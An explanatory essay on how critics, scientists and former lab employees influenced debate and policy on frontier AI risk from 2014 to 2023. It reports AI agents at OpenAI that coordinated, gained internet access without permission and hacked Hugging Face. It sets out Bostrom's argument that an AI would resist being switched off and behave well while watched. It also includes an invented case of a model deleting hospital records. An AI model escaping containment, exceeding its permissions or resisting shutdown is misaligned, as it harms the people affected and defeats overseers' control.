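# How outside critics and former insiders have shaped public debate about frontier AI risk

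## Who gives the warnings, and how their influence can be judged

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The few companies that build them are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A general-purpose system can do many tasks, such as writing text and computer code or answering scientific questions, while older AI programs did one thing, such as play chess. Since 2014, scientists, public figures, campaigners and people who left these labs have publicly warned that the technology could cause a catastrophe. Over the same years, governments passed laws on AI and the labs adopted safety policies. It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused, because there were also new AI systems, accidents and commercial pressures.

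### The feared catastrophes

The gravest fear is existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, but people also fear smaller disasters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to produce, sorts the dangers into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as upheaval in the labour market.

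Malicious use, or misuse, means deliberately using AI to do harm, for instance by attacking computer networks or developing a biological weapon. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop such a weapon. That result reflects the limits of the tests as well as the abilities of the models. Practical obstacles to making the weapons remain, and Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* highlights the safety report's caveat that the increase in real-world risk is substantially uncertain.

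Loss of control is the hypothesised situation in which, as ASIS International summarises it, at least one AI system operates beyond anyone's control. The worry starts with alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. A badly aligned system is only a nuisance while people can correct it or switch it off, but it becomes more dangerous as it gets better at preventing them. The fear is therefore mainly about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, which nobody has built. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a smaller failure of containment that has already happened. OpenAI had assigned security tests to roughly 1,200 AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, which were supposed to work in isolation from one another.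 The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained internet access without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

Chan and colleagues focus mainly on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little human involvement. Each better system can do more of the research, and do it faster, but each improvement also tends to be harder to find than the last. Researchers measure the balance between these effects with a number, r, the returns to research effort. If r is below 1, progress fades even after AI has taken over all the research. If r is exactly 1, progress continues at a steady rate, and if r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays there. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that at those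 values, with full automation and no other bottleneck, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half.

The argument could fail because of the other bottlenecks. Nobody yet knows whether experiments need proportionally more computing power as the largest training runs grow. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not set off such an explosion. If one happened anyway, society would have less time to prepare for misuse, and people would understand less and less of the systems they were meant to supervise. Chan and colleagues also fear that a state or company with a sudden lead could escape the checks that other states, companies and branches of government place on it.

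Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks comes slowly, so governments that act early may entrench measures that do not work, but waiting may leave people exposed. A minister who cannot wait for conclusive data has to decide whom to believe, so the people who issue warnings matter more than they would in a field with better measurements.

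Some of them state a P(doom), their own estimate of the probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe, which is based on judgement rather than measurement. In 2024 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton put his at 10 to 20 per cent after taking the views of others into account, and said on the same occasion that his independent impression was more than 50 per cent. Speakers also differ on what counts as doom, over how many years, and on whether they assume that someone will build superintelligence. When AI Impacts, a research group, asked AI researchers in 2023 about the chance of human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years, the mean answer was 14.4 per cent and the median 5 per cent, because a minority with high estimates raised the mean.

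### The speakers and their claims to belief

Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the Safety Report, speak as eminent scientists who helped to invent the methods on which current systems run. Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk freely about the risk. Their expertise is in how the systems learn, but a forecast of extinction also depends on politics, economics and human behaviour. Eminent scientists also disagree about the risk. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the probability of extinction below 0.01 per cent.

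A former insider is someone who worked at a frontier lab, or sat on its board, and speaks publicly after leaving. They may know which tests the company skipped or which objections its managers overruled. Many also held shares or well-paid posts, and giving up money to speak is some evidence of sincerity. But sincere people can still be wrong, and they can hold grievances over promotion or a lost internal argument. Their knowledge also becomes outdated quickly, because the industry replaces its products every few months. Those who leave without speaking publicly are not necessarily content, since some may have signed non-disparagement agreements, which are contracts in which a departing employee promises not to criticise the company. OpenAI used such contracts until 2024.

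Current employees have more recent knowledge and risk their jobs by speaking out. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Sceptics reply that the signatories still draw salaries from these companies, and that saying a product might end the world also advertises its power. Insiders and academics also work together. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote the 2026 paper on automated AI research with Hinton, Bengio and other academics, so if a government acts on it, nobody will be able to separate the academics' influence from the insiders'.

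Outside critics try to influence frontier labs or their regulation without having worked for a lab. They include advocacy groups such as the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark co-founded. These groups can claim independence because the labs do not pay their wages, but they rely on donations, and an organisation that exists to fight a danger has a reason to keep it in the news.

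Critics who focus on present harms object to discrimination by automated systems, loss of privacy, unlicensed use of creative work and the environmental cost of computing. Unlike those who warn of extinction, they can point to people already harmed. Many regard talk of catastrophe as a distraction that flatters AI companies. The two sets of concerns do compete for attention. The 2025 edition of the Safety Report covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, but the 2026 edition dropped them to concentrate on frontier risks. Bengio explains the narrower scope as complementing other work, including that of a United Nations scientific panel.

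### Leaving and objecting

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, is the classic account of the choice that employees face. When an organisation declines, its members or customers can leave (exit) or stay and object (voice). For example, a safety researcher can exit by quietly taking a job elsewhere or use voice by protesting at a staff meeting.

The possibility of exit strengthens voice, because managers listen to people who might credibly leave. Actual departures can weaken it, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they were the most likely to complain. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, whose most demanding customers switched to lorries and left behind those least inclined to press for better service. He argued that loyalty delays departures, which gives objections time to work. But loyalty can also keep people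 too long, and he criticised American officials who opposed the Vietnam War in private but would not resign in protest.

Hirschman added that someone who leaves an organisation whose failures harm everybody is still exposed to those failures, unlike a customer who switches brands of toothpaste, and so has reason to keep objecting from outside. A public resignation from an AI lab is an exit of this kind. News coverage seldom mentions that when someone resigns and becomes a public critic, the lab loses an internal one.

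### From a warning to a decision

Before a warning affects policy, journalists usually have to cover it, the coverage has to affect public opinion, and a decision-maker has to feel pressure from the public. Social scientists have studied parts of this process for decades.

Agenda setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people consider important, as distinct from what they think about them. After a month of front-page stories, a voter may name AI among the country's main problems without changing her mind about how to regulate it. *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media*, published by McCombs and Shaw in 1972, was the first empirical study of the effect. During the 1968 US presidential campaign, they asked 100 undecided voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, to name the key issues, regardless of what the candidates were saying. They also measured how prominently nine newspapers,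 magazines and television broadcasts covered each issue. The correlation between the voters' emphasis on the issues and that of the major news items was 0.967, where 1 would be a perfect match.

McCombs and Shaw did not call this proof. Voters and editors might have responded separately to the same events, or editors might have followed their readers' interests. They replied that hardly anyone sees a presidential campaign except through the media, and that journalists and their audiences usually disagree about what is newsworthy. Both replies are reasonable for 1968, but the study compared one group of voters with total coverage on a handful of issues, so it cannot show that any individual changed priorities after reading the news. The first reply is weaker for AI, because millions of people use chatbots at work or live near a data centre and can form a view of the technology without news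 coverage.

Weaver, McCombs and Shaw (2004) recount how research has since moved on from the prominence of issues to their attributes, the aspects of an issue that the news stresses. If the additional stories about AI are about jobs or electricity bills, we can learn little from them about the effect of a warning of extinction.

The Overton window is the range of positions a politician can hold at a given time without serious political consequences. Joseph Overton, an analyst at a free-market think tank in Michigan, developed the idea in the 1990s. Calling for a pause in AI development would once have made a US senator seem eccentric, but by September 2026 Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to impose one. The concept is better at describing such a shift than explaining it, because observers generally conclude that the window has moved from the fact that politicians have started to speak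 out. Saying afterwards that they spoke out because the window had moved is circular.

*Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) gives a less flattering account of how opinions spread. People judge a danger to be likelier when examples come easily to mind, and repetition makes examples come easily. An availability cascade occurs when a belief gains plausibility through repetition, whether or not it is true. Someone who sees the same resignation post shared fifty times in a day may take the danger for established fact, though all fifty copies rest on one person's word. People join a cascade for two reasons. Some adopt the belief because they lack information and assume that others have it, which is often sensible. Others profess it to win approval or avoid disapproval, whatever they privately think.

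Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for activists, officials, companies and others who try to start cascades to advance an agenda, whether selfish or altruistic. They think these campaigns often do good by getting the public to face a neglected problem, and their examples of cascades include the struggle for black civil rights. They also blame cascades for costly scares over minor risks. The alarm about AI could therefore be a cascade and still be justified. Lichtenberg points out that a large audience does not confirm a warning either, using the post in which Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 as an example. It drew more than 100 million views, while a very similar post by Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI in 2024, drew 6.1 million.

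Any step between a warning and a decision can fail. Reporters may cover a resignation as a boardroom quarrel and leave out the danger that the employee described. Coverage may make AI seem more important to people without changing their opinions about it. Opinion may grow stronger for reasons unrelated to the warning; Lichtenberg cites a 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 77 per cent of respondents worried that data centres would raise electricity rates. Strong opinion may also lead to no decision, or to a decision about something else.

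Decisions differ in weight. A voluntary commitment is a company's safety promise that no law enforces, whereas whistleblower protection is law that forbids punishing workers who report specified kinds of danger or wrongdoing. Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter, can undo state laws that critics helped pass. Critics can also influence policy without drawing public attention, as when a scientist persuades a minister in private. Counts of views, articles or worried poll respondents are therefore evidence only of audience size, press coverage or public concern, respectively.

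### The four tests of influence

To judge whether a warning caused a decision, one can put four questions to the record.

1. Was the demand specific? If a critic asks a company to "take safety seriously", almost anything the company does next will seem to fit. A request for a named measure, with a date or a number attached, can be compared with the outcome.

2. Did the change follow closely? A short interval leaves less room for other causes. The date to look for is when work on the measure began, since a law signed a month after an open letter may have been in draft for a year. This test is unfair to slow influence, such as that of a book on a student who becomes a regulator ten years later.

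3. Did the decision-maker cite the warning? Private minutes and drafts are better evidence here than press releases. A politician may quote a famous scientist in support of a bill she already wanted, and a company may prefer not to admit that a critic moved it, so neither a citation nor its absence is conclusive.

4. Can rival causes be excluded? The usual rivals are a new AI system, an accident, a commercial interest and some other grievance against the industry. It helps to find a comparable company or government that faced the same pressures without the warning, and to see what it did.

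A warning's specificity, timing and citation can make its influence plausible, but establishing that influence requires addressing other possible causes. Influence can also be partial, since a warning may speed up a decision or change its terms without being the reason for it.

In an invented example, an engineer named Ines resigns from a lab called Calder on 1 March and publishes an essay whose only demand is that independent testers get every new model for 30 days before its release. Forty million people see the essay, and in a poll that month, twice as many people as before name AI among the country's main problems. On 20 April, Calder announces that outside testers will get each new model for 21 days, and its chief executive writes that the company "listened to former colleagues".

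Ines has a good case so far. The demand was specific, and the outcome was of the kind demanded, though not the length. Seven weeks is a short interval. The chief executive did refer to the warning, in a vague phrase that required nothing of the company and made it look responsive.

Calder's testing policy may have had causes other than the warnings. On 10 April, one of the company's models deleted a hospital's records during a trial. Calder also had a commercial interest in testing, because its insurer had said in January that it would not renew the company's cover without outside testing. Other possible causes fit less well. Calder released no new system that spring, and residents protesting against one of its data centres were concerned about water, which a testing policy would do nothing to address.

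Suppose Calder's papers later become public and include a draft contract with a testing firm, dated 12 February, for a 14-day testing period. The draft predates both Ines's resignation and the hospital's loss of its records, so neither event can have led to the decision to use outside testers. The insurer's letter probably did. Board minutes from 15 March, before the accident, show that the directors discussed the essay and raised the period to 21 days. A competitor with the same insurer but no public resignation settled on 14 days, so Ines's warning very likely gained the testers one extra week. Anyone who had only the essay, the poll and the announcement would have credited her with the whole policy.

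## Early warnings and the first open letters, 2014 to 2022

In 2014 several famous people publicly warned that AI might end the human race, and the press paid more attention to who they were than to their reasons. One widely shared warning was *Stephen Hawking*, an essay The Independent published that May. The headline named only Hawking, but he wrote the essay with the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the only one of the four who worked on AI.

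The four scientists wrote their article in response to *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about a superhuman machine. They argued that no law of physics limits advanced thought to brains, and that a machine cleverer than people could redesign itself repeatedly. In the long run, they wrote, the effect of AI "depends on whether it can be controlled at all". They said hardly anyone studied the problem outside a few non-profit institutes, and named four. One was the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had founded two months earlier with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; the physicist Anthony Aguirre; Viktoriya Krakovna, who later worked at DeepMind; and the researcher Meia Chita-Tegmark. The Independent's notes on the authors did not mention Tegmark's connection to the institute.

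The website io9 reported that, according to Hawking, AI could be our "worst mistake in history". The essay he co-wrote used that phrase about dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction. In *Stephen Hawking did not just predict the end of civilization*, Klee objected that "one measured column" had caused a panic because Hawking was one of its writers. Klee was right about the headlines, but he made the essay seem milder than it was by leaving out the passage on control.

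Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, made his best-known remark about AI in October 2014, while answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reports that he guessed AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour national and international oversight. He also compared work on AI to summoning a demon. TechNewsWorld's *Elon Musk Calls for Preventive AI Demon Wrangling* noted that Musk spent more than an hour answering questions on electric cars, Mars and high-speed transport, and only seconds on AI. Kedmey's headline, *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’* (2014), mentioned the demon but not his support for oversight.

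Hawking gave his bluntest warning, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in reply to a question about his new speech software, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* (December 2014). The article also quotes the creator of a chatbot, who was more hopeful.

### The argument behind the headlines

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, had set out the reasoning at length that summer in his book *Superintelligence*, which Musk recommended on Twitter in August. Bostrom argued that recursive self-improvement might quickly take a machine from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Greater intelligence would not give it better aims, because almost any level of intelligence can serve almost any goal. His example was a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. Whatever its goal, the machine would do better at it by acquiring resources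 and stopping people from switching it off. Tests might not expose the danger, since a clever system would have reason to behave well while people could still stop it. Bostrom concluded that people must learn to control such a machine before they build one, because they might not get a second attempt.

Critics attacked both the argument and its timing. Yann LeCun said it was too early to research how to control a superintelligence when nobody knew what form it would take. Tegmark replied in an interview with IEEE Spectrum that not knowing exactly what will go wrong is no reason to avoid thinking about it. The psychologist Steven Pinker said in 2018 that if Musk were serious he would stop building self-driving cars. Fortune (2018) reported Musk's reply that a car's narrow abilities have little in common with a general AI that has an open-ended goal and a million times the computing power.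 Musk's distinction rebuts Pinker's jibe but gives no reason to think that anyone would build such a general AI soon. On timing, the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) cites a survey of the most-cited AI scientists, who strongly expected machines able to do most human jobs within the century but thought it very hard to say when.

A single sentence from Hawking was news in itself, while Bostrom's case took a whole book and there was no accident for reporters to cover. The emphasis on celebrities made it easy for sceptics to reply that the people who were worried did not understand AI. Krakovna (2015) complained of the media's relentless focus on public figures and pointed readers to a list of eminent AI researchers who shared some of the concern.

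### The open letter of January 2015

The Future of Life Institute wanted AI researchers to speak for themselves. In early January 2015 it held a private conference in Puerto Rico with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a research centre at Cambridge. CRASSH, a humanities centre there, reported that Tallinn, a co-founder of both organisations, paid for the conference. The institute circulated an open letter among the participants and published it about a week later.

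The four-paragraph open letter *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) declared that research on making AI systems robust and beneficial "is both important and timely". Its strongest demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do", and it did not call for a pause, a law or any other limit. Tegmark wanted wording that could be signed both by people who feared superintelligence and by people who did not, such as Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who thought one-sided coverage was damaging his field's reputation.

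Russell, Tegmark and the researcher Daniel Dewey wrote the twelve-page research agenda that accompanied the letter. Much of it concerned near-term matters such as lost jobs, privacy, autonomous weapons and who is liable when a self-driving car crashes. They divided the technical work into four problems:

- Verification asks whether engineers built the system correctly, for instance whether a car's software really does brake when its instructions require it.
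- Validity asks whether they built the right system, since a car can follow its instructions perfectly and still do harm if the instructions are bad.
- Security means keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
- Control asks whether people can still correct a system that turns out to be wrong.

The agenda extended the same problems to far more capable machines and ended with a quotation from Eric Horvitz, a research director at Microsoft, who worried that people could one day lose control of a superintelligence. A researcher who cared only about safer cars could therefore sign the same letter as Bostrom.

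The 2015 open letter on AI research had more than 70 initial signatories, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). They included Horvitz, Russell, all three founders of DeepMind and the president of the main American association of AI researchers, as well as Hawking, Musk and Bostrom. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted over 8,000 signatories. The signatures were evidence against the claim that only outsiders were worried, but the letter's wording was so mild that signing it is poor evidence that someone feared extinction. A BBC headline read "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", although the signatories had made no such pledge.

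### The grants

Days later, on 15 January, CSER (2015) announced that Musk was giving $10 million for a research programme run by the Future of Life Institute, mostly for technical work. Almost 300 teams applied. In July Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, named 37 winners, who would share about $7 million over three years. Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015) described the purpose as keeping AI from "going down Skynet's path", a reference to the murderous computer in the *Terminator* films. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to Bostrom for a centre on AI policy. One of the smallest, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, which later surveyed AI researchers about extinction. Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, wrote that this and a second grant would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016.

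The research grants are the clearest result of the early warnings. The letter's signatories had asked for research, and the first money for it came three days after publication, though it is less clear that the letter was the cause. Musk, the donor, already advised both organisers, had attended the conference and had been voicing his fears for months. The letter and the donation both seem to have come out of that conference. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, is a better example of outside money, adding $1,186,000 to a grant round that the institute had planned at about $6 million.

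The programme also helped to make AI safety an ordinary research subject. In 2016 researchers from Google, OpenAI and two universities published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which turned worries about AI into practical questions, such as how to stop a cleaning robot from knocking over a vase when that is the quickest way across a room. One of the institute's grants supported Paul Christiano, a co-author, according to the paper's acknowledgements. The lead authors, Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, later helped to found Anthropic.

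In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute published a second open letter, which made a firmer demand than the first but achieved less. It called for a global ban on offensive autonomous weapons, and the institute's *Summer 2015 Newsletter* (2015) reported thousands of signatures. Anyone could check whether such a ban had been adopted, but it required rival armies to give up these weapons. No treaty banning them existed by the end of 2022.

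### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the institute held a second conference at Asilomar in California, where geneticists had agreed on limits to their own experiments in 1975. The participants adopted 23 principles for AI, each supported by at least 90 per cent of them. The 2015 signatories had asked for research, but the Asilomar principles set rules of conduct for the people building AI and put the extreme dangers in the main text instead of an attachment. One principle requires strict safety measures for systems designed to improve themselves recursively. Another is that development teams should cooperate so that competition does not lead them to cut corners on safety.

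Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio both signed the Asilomar principles. LeCun's signature suggests how little the principles committed anyone to, since he thought work on controlling superintelligence was premature. None of the principles had a deadline, a numerical target or anyone to enforce it. California's legislature endorsed them in a 2018 resolution that had no legal force. That year OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that came close to human-level general AI before it did. The promise resembles the Asilomar principle on racing, and people from OpenAI had been at Asilomar, but the company's founders had already worried about a race before the meeting.

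### Who shaped public fears

The best evidence on how the warnings of 2014 affected the public comes from Neri and Cozman's *The role of experts in the public perception of risk of artificial intelligence* (2020). They studied Twitter data from 2007 to 2018 to find out when significant numbers of people began to associate AI with risk, and which risks they associated with it. They interpreted the data using the social amplification of risk, a theory in which scientists, journalists and ordinary people each strengthen or weaken a message about danger before passing it on.

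Neri and Cozman found that Twitter users mostly associated AI risk with existential risk, and that this association became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed the change to experts taking public positions, because no disaster had occurred that could explain it. Musk's remark about the demon and Hawking's BBC interview both fall in that quarter, while Bostrom's book and the essay in The Independent came out earlier. The timing suggests that short statements by celebrities influenced Twitter users more than the longer arguments did, though the book may have needed a few months to find readers.

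The study has limits. Twitter users are not the general public, and a tweet that links AI with extinction may be a joke. Neri and Cozman acknowledged that they had not analysed who passed the message to whom, which they would need to do to trace how it spread. Their result also concerns only talk of AI's risks. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of three decades of New York Times articles that found more optimism than pessimism in coverage of AI as a whole.

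Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, agrees that prominent individuals drove the debate but disputes that they were experts. Galanos calls them "expanding experts", people with undoubted authority in one field who speak on another, and finds AI specialists largely absent from the discussion. That is a fair description of press coverage in 2014, but it fits the 2015 letter badly because Russell and Horvitz had spent their careers on AI.

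### The response of governments

Galanos also traces the celebrities' statements into policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States, though some officials cited the warnings in order to reject them. A 2016 White House report concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have little impact on current policy. In 2018 a House of Lords committee judged the real risks to be "of a far more mundane, yet still pressing, nature". The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* criticised that passage for overlooking existential risk.

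The early warnings contained few proposals that officials could adopt. Musk had suggested "some regulatory oversight" without saying what should be overseen, and the signatories of the 2015 open letter had not asked for regulation. The European Commission's proposed AI Act of April 2021 concentrated on uses such as hiring, credit scoring and facial recognition, where critics of present harms had documented cases. In one sentence of its national AI strategy of September 2021, the British government promised to take the long-term risk of non-aligned general AI seriously, but no law followed from it by the end of 2022.

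### Gebru's departure from Google

In 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with several colleagues, including the linguist Emily Bender. The paper is about large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing. They argued that training ever larger models uses a great deal of energy, while the people most likely to suffer from climate change benefit least. They said the training text, mostly from the internet, over-represents dominant groups and contains abuse, and there is too much text for anyone to check fully. They also warned that readers take fluent text as a sign of understanding, although the model only strings words together according to probability, like a parrot.

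Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it. She asked who had reviewed it and on what grounds, and said she would arrange to leave if she was not told. She also sent colleagues an email criticising the company's record on diversity. On 2 December 2020 Google ended her employment immediately. Google said it had accepted her resignation, but she said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, said the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Nearly 2,700 Google employees signed a protest.

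The protest led Google to change some of its employment practices. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, apologised within days for how the episode had made staff feel. In February 2021, after an internal review, the company announced new procedures for sensitive departures and tied some executives' pay to diversity goals, changes it linked to Timnit Gebru's departure. The protest had no comparable effect on Google's work on large language models, the subject of the paper. Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, the team's other leader, that same February, and in April 2022 it presented PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, about three times as many as OpenAI's GPT-3.

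Gebru later founded an independent research institute with funding from charitable foundations. The dispute brought the paper far more readers than it would otherwise have had, and she became one of the best-known critics of the harms the companies were already causing. Her case also set a pattern for later departures, in which a disagreement about research was mixed with a complaint about treatment, and each side could emphasize whichever helped its case.

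### The founding of Anthropic

Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015, partly because they feared that a single company would control advanced AI. The early warnings thus helped lead to the creation of another AI developer. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit arm and received a $1 billion investment from Microsoft.

OpenAI announced at the end of December 2020 that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving. Over the following months he, his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues founded Anthropic. Some of these internal critics had led the work on GPT-3. They published no protest when they left. Dario Amodei later said the group had believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that this made work on safety essential. He denied that the Microsoft deal was the reason they left, and said that people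 who disagree with an organisation's vision do better to pursue their own than to keep arguing. Tallinn, who had paid for the Puerto Rico conference, led Anthropic's first investment round of $124 million in May 2021.

In Hirschman's terms, this was exit with very little public voice. The founders made no demand that OpenAI could accept or refuse, so there is nothing to compare its later actions with. Their supporters argued that safety researchers need to study the most capable models, and that a careful company can set standards for its rivals. Critics replied that a new competitor would speed up the race the founders feared, and that the founders stood to get rich from it. By its own account, Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released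 Claude commercially the following March, the same month the Future of Life Institute published a letter calling for a pause.

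## The warnings of spring 2023 and the response of governments

The Future of Life Institute published its pause letter four months after ChatGPT's release and shortly after OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. Two more warnings followed within ten weeks. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to talk about the dangers of AI, and the heads of three frontier labs signed a statement about extinction. By the end of the year, the European Union had agreed on a law with rules for the most capable models, President Joe Biden had signed an executive order on AI, and Britain had hosted an AI summit. It is hard to say how much of this the warnings caused, because ministers and legislators could by then try the technology themselves.

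### The letter asking for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It said the pause should be public and verifiable and include every important developer. If the labs could not arrange this quickly, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent specialists would audit compliance. The letter also proposed government measures, including new regulators, tracking of the most capable systems and of large concentrations of computing power, watermarks on AI output, and liability for harm.

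Unlike the 2015 letter, which had asked only for research, this one specified who should pause, for how long and above what threshold, so anyone could check whether the labs complied. The threshold was vague, however, because nobody had defined "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) suggested measuring power by the amount of computation in a training run, but gave no figure. It stressed that only a few companies could train such models, so most AI research would continue.

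The institute's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and the heads of several advocacy groups. More than 1,100 people had signed it by 29 March, when Fortune (2023) covered the launch, and the institute counted 27,565 signatures by 5 May. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and three researchers at DeepMind, but not the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic.

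The letter leaked before its planned release, and pranksters added names to the list. Yann LeCun publicly denied signing, though Smithsonian Magazine's *The ‘Godfather of A.I.’ Now Warns of Its Dangers* still listed him as a signatory. The institute then tightened its checks on signatures. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* was the letter's first reference, but Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors on that paper replied that talk of future catastrophe distracted from harms already happening. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about superintelligence for two decades, objected in *Time* that six months was far too short and that the pause should be indefinite and worldwide.

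The institute claimed some early results. That same week an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to halt new GPT releases, and UNESCO used the letter to press its member states to apply the ethical principles they had already adopted. The complaint is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because the group's president, Marc Rotenberg, also signed the letter.

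### What the signatories wanted

Reporters and critics often treated the signatures as a count of people who feared extinction. In *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), two students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), asked some of the signatories about their views. They emailed 143 early signatories, mainly the first hundred with public addresses and those connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 people. Those without time for an interview could fill in a form, where they could explain why they had signed and what they hoped would follow. They could also rate, from 1 to 5, their agreement with statements such as that a moratorium was necessary, that one would happen, and that accidentally misaligned AI was a greater concern than deliberate misuse.

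Almost none of the respondents had signed the letter with much hope of a six-month pause, and one had not read all of it. A large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of it described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong, but saw that the famous names could give the letter public impact.

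The signatories interviewed wanted the letter to attract attention. Some hoped to give developers an excuse to slow down. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, said the letter gave "some cover to companies for being cautious". Others were addressing governments. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that regulators would make a difference but a thousand signatures would not. Most mentioned lost jobs, and others talked about disinformation, fraud, weapons, users' attachment to chatbots, the treatment of workers who label data, and the growing power of a few companies. A few feared extinction. James Koppel, who trains software engineers, argued that even a 1 per cent chance of it was reason enough not to build systems beyond GPT-4.

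The sample is small, at 21 conversations. About a quarter of those contacted replied, and MIT is over-represented. Struckman and Kupiec wrote the paper for a course, without peer review, and let the interviewees approve how they appeared in it. The paper is still good evidence that many prominent signatories had other reasons for signing, since even a small sample can show that such people existed.

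The finding also makes it harder to judge whether the letter worked. It failed completely to bring about the pause it demanded, but it did well at getting what these signatories wanted, which was attention from companies, officials and the public. Almost any later debate about AI would count as success by that standard, so it is much harder to test whether the signatories achieved their private aims than whether the pause happened.

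### Geoffrey Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May Hinton confirmed that he had left Google, where he had worked for a decade. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google" and denied leaving to criticise the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly".

AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reports that Geoffrey Hinton no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more. He regarded Google as a careful steward of AI until Microsoft added GPT-4 to its Bing search engine, which pushed Google to release its own products faster. He feared that this competition might be impossible to stop.

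Hinton had not signed the pause letter. He told CNN that the United States should not stop while countries such as China carried on. Fortune (2023) quotes him calling a pause "utterly unrealistic" and saying that he had no simple solution and was not sure one existed. But he also told the *New York Times* that companies should not scale the technology up further until they understood whether they could control it. The two positions are compatible if he thought a pause was desirable but competition would prevent it.

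He therefore left without making a demand that a company or government could accept or refuse. In Hirschman's terms, he combined exit with voice, but he addressed the whole industry instead of his employer. News organisations could easily tell the story of an inventor of the technology who had turned against it, and he gave many interviews that month. He also became an obvious choice to head the next warning.

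### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word *Statement on AI Risk*. Its signatories declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They did not call for a law, a pause or spending.

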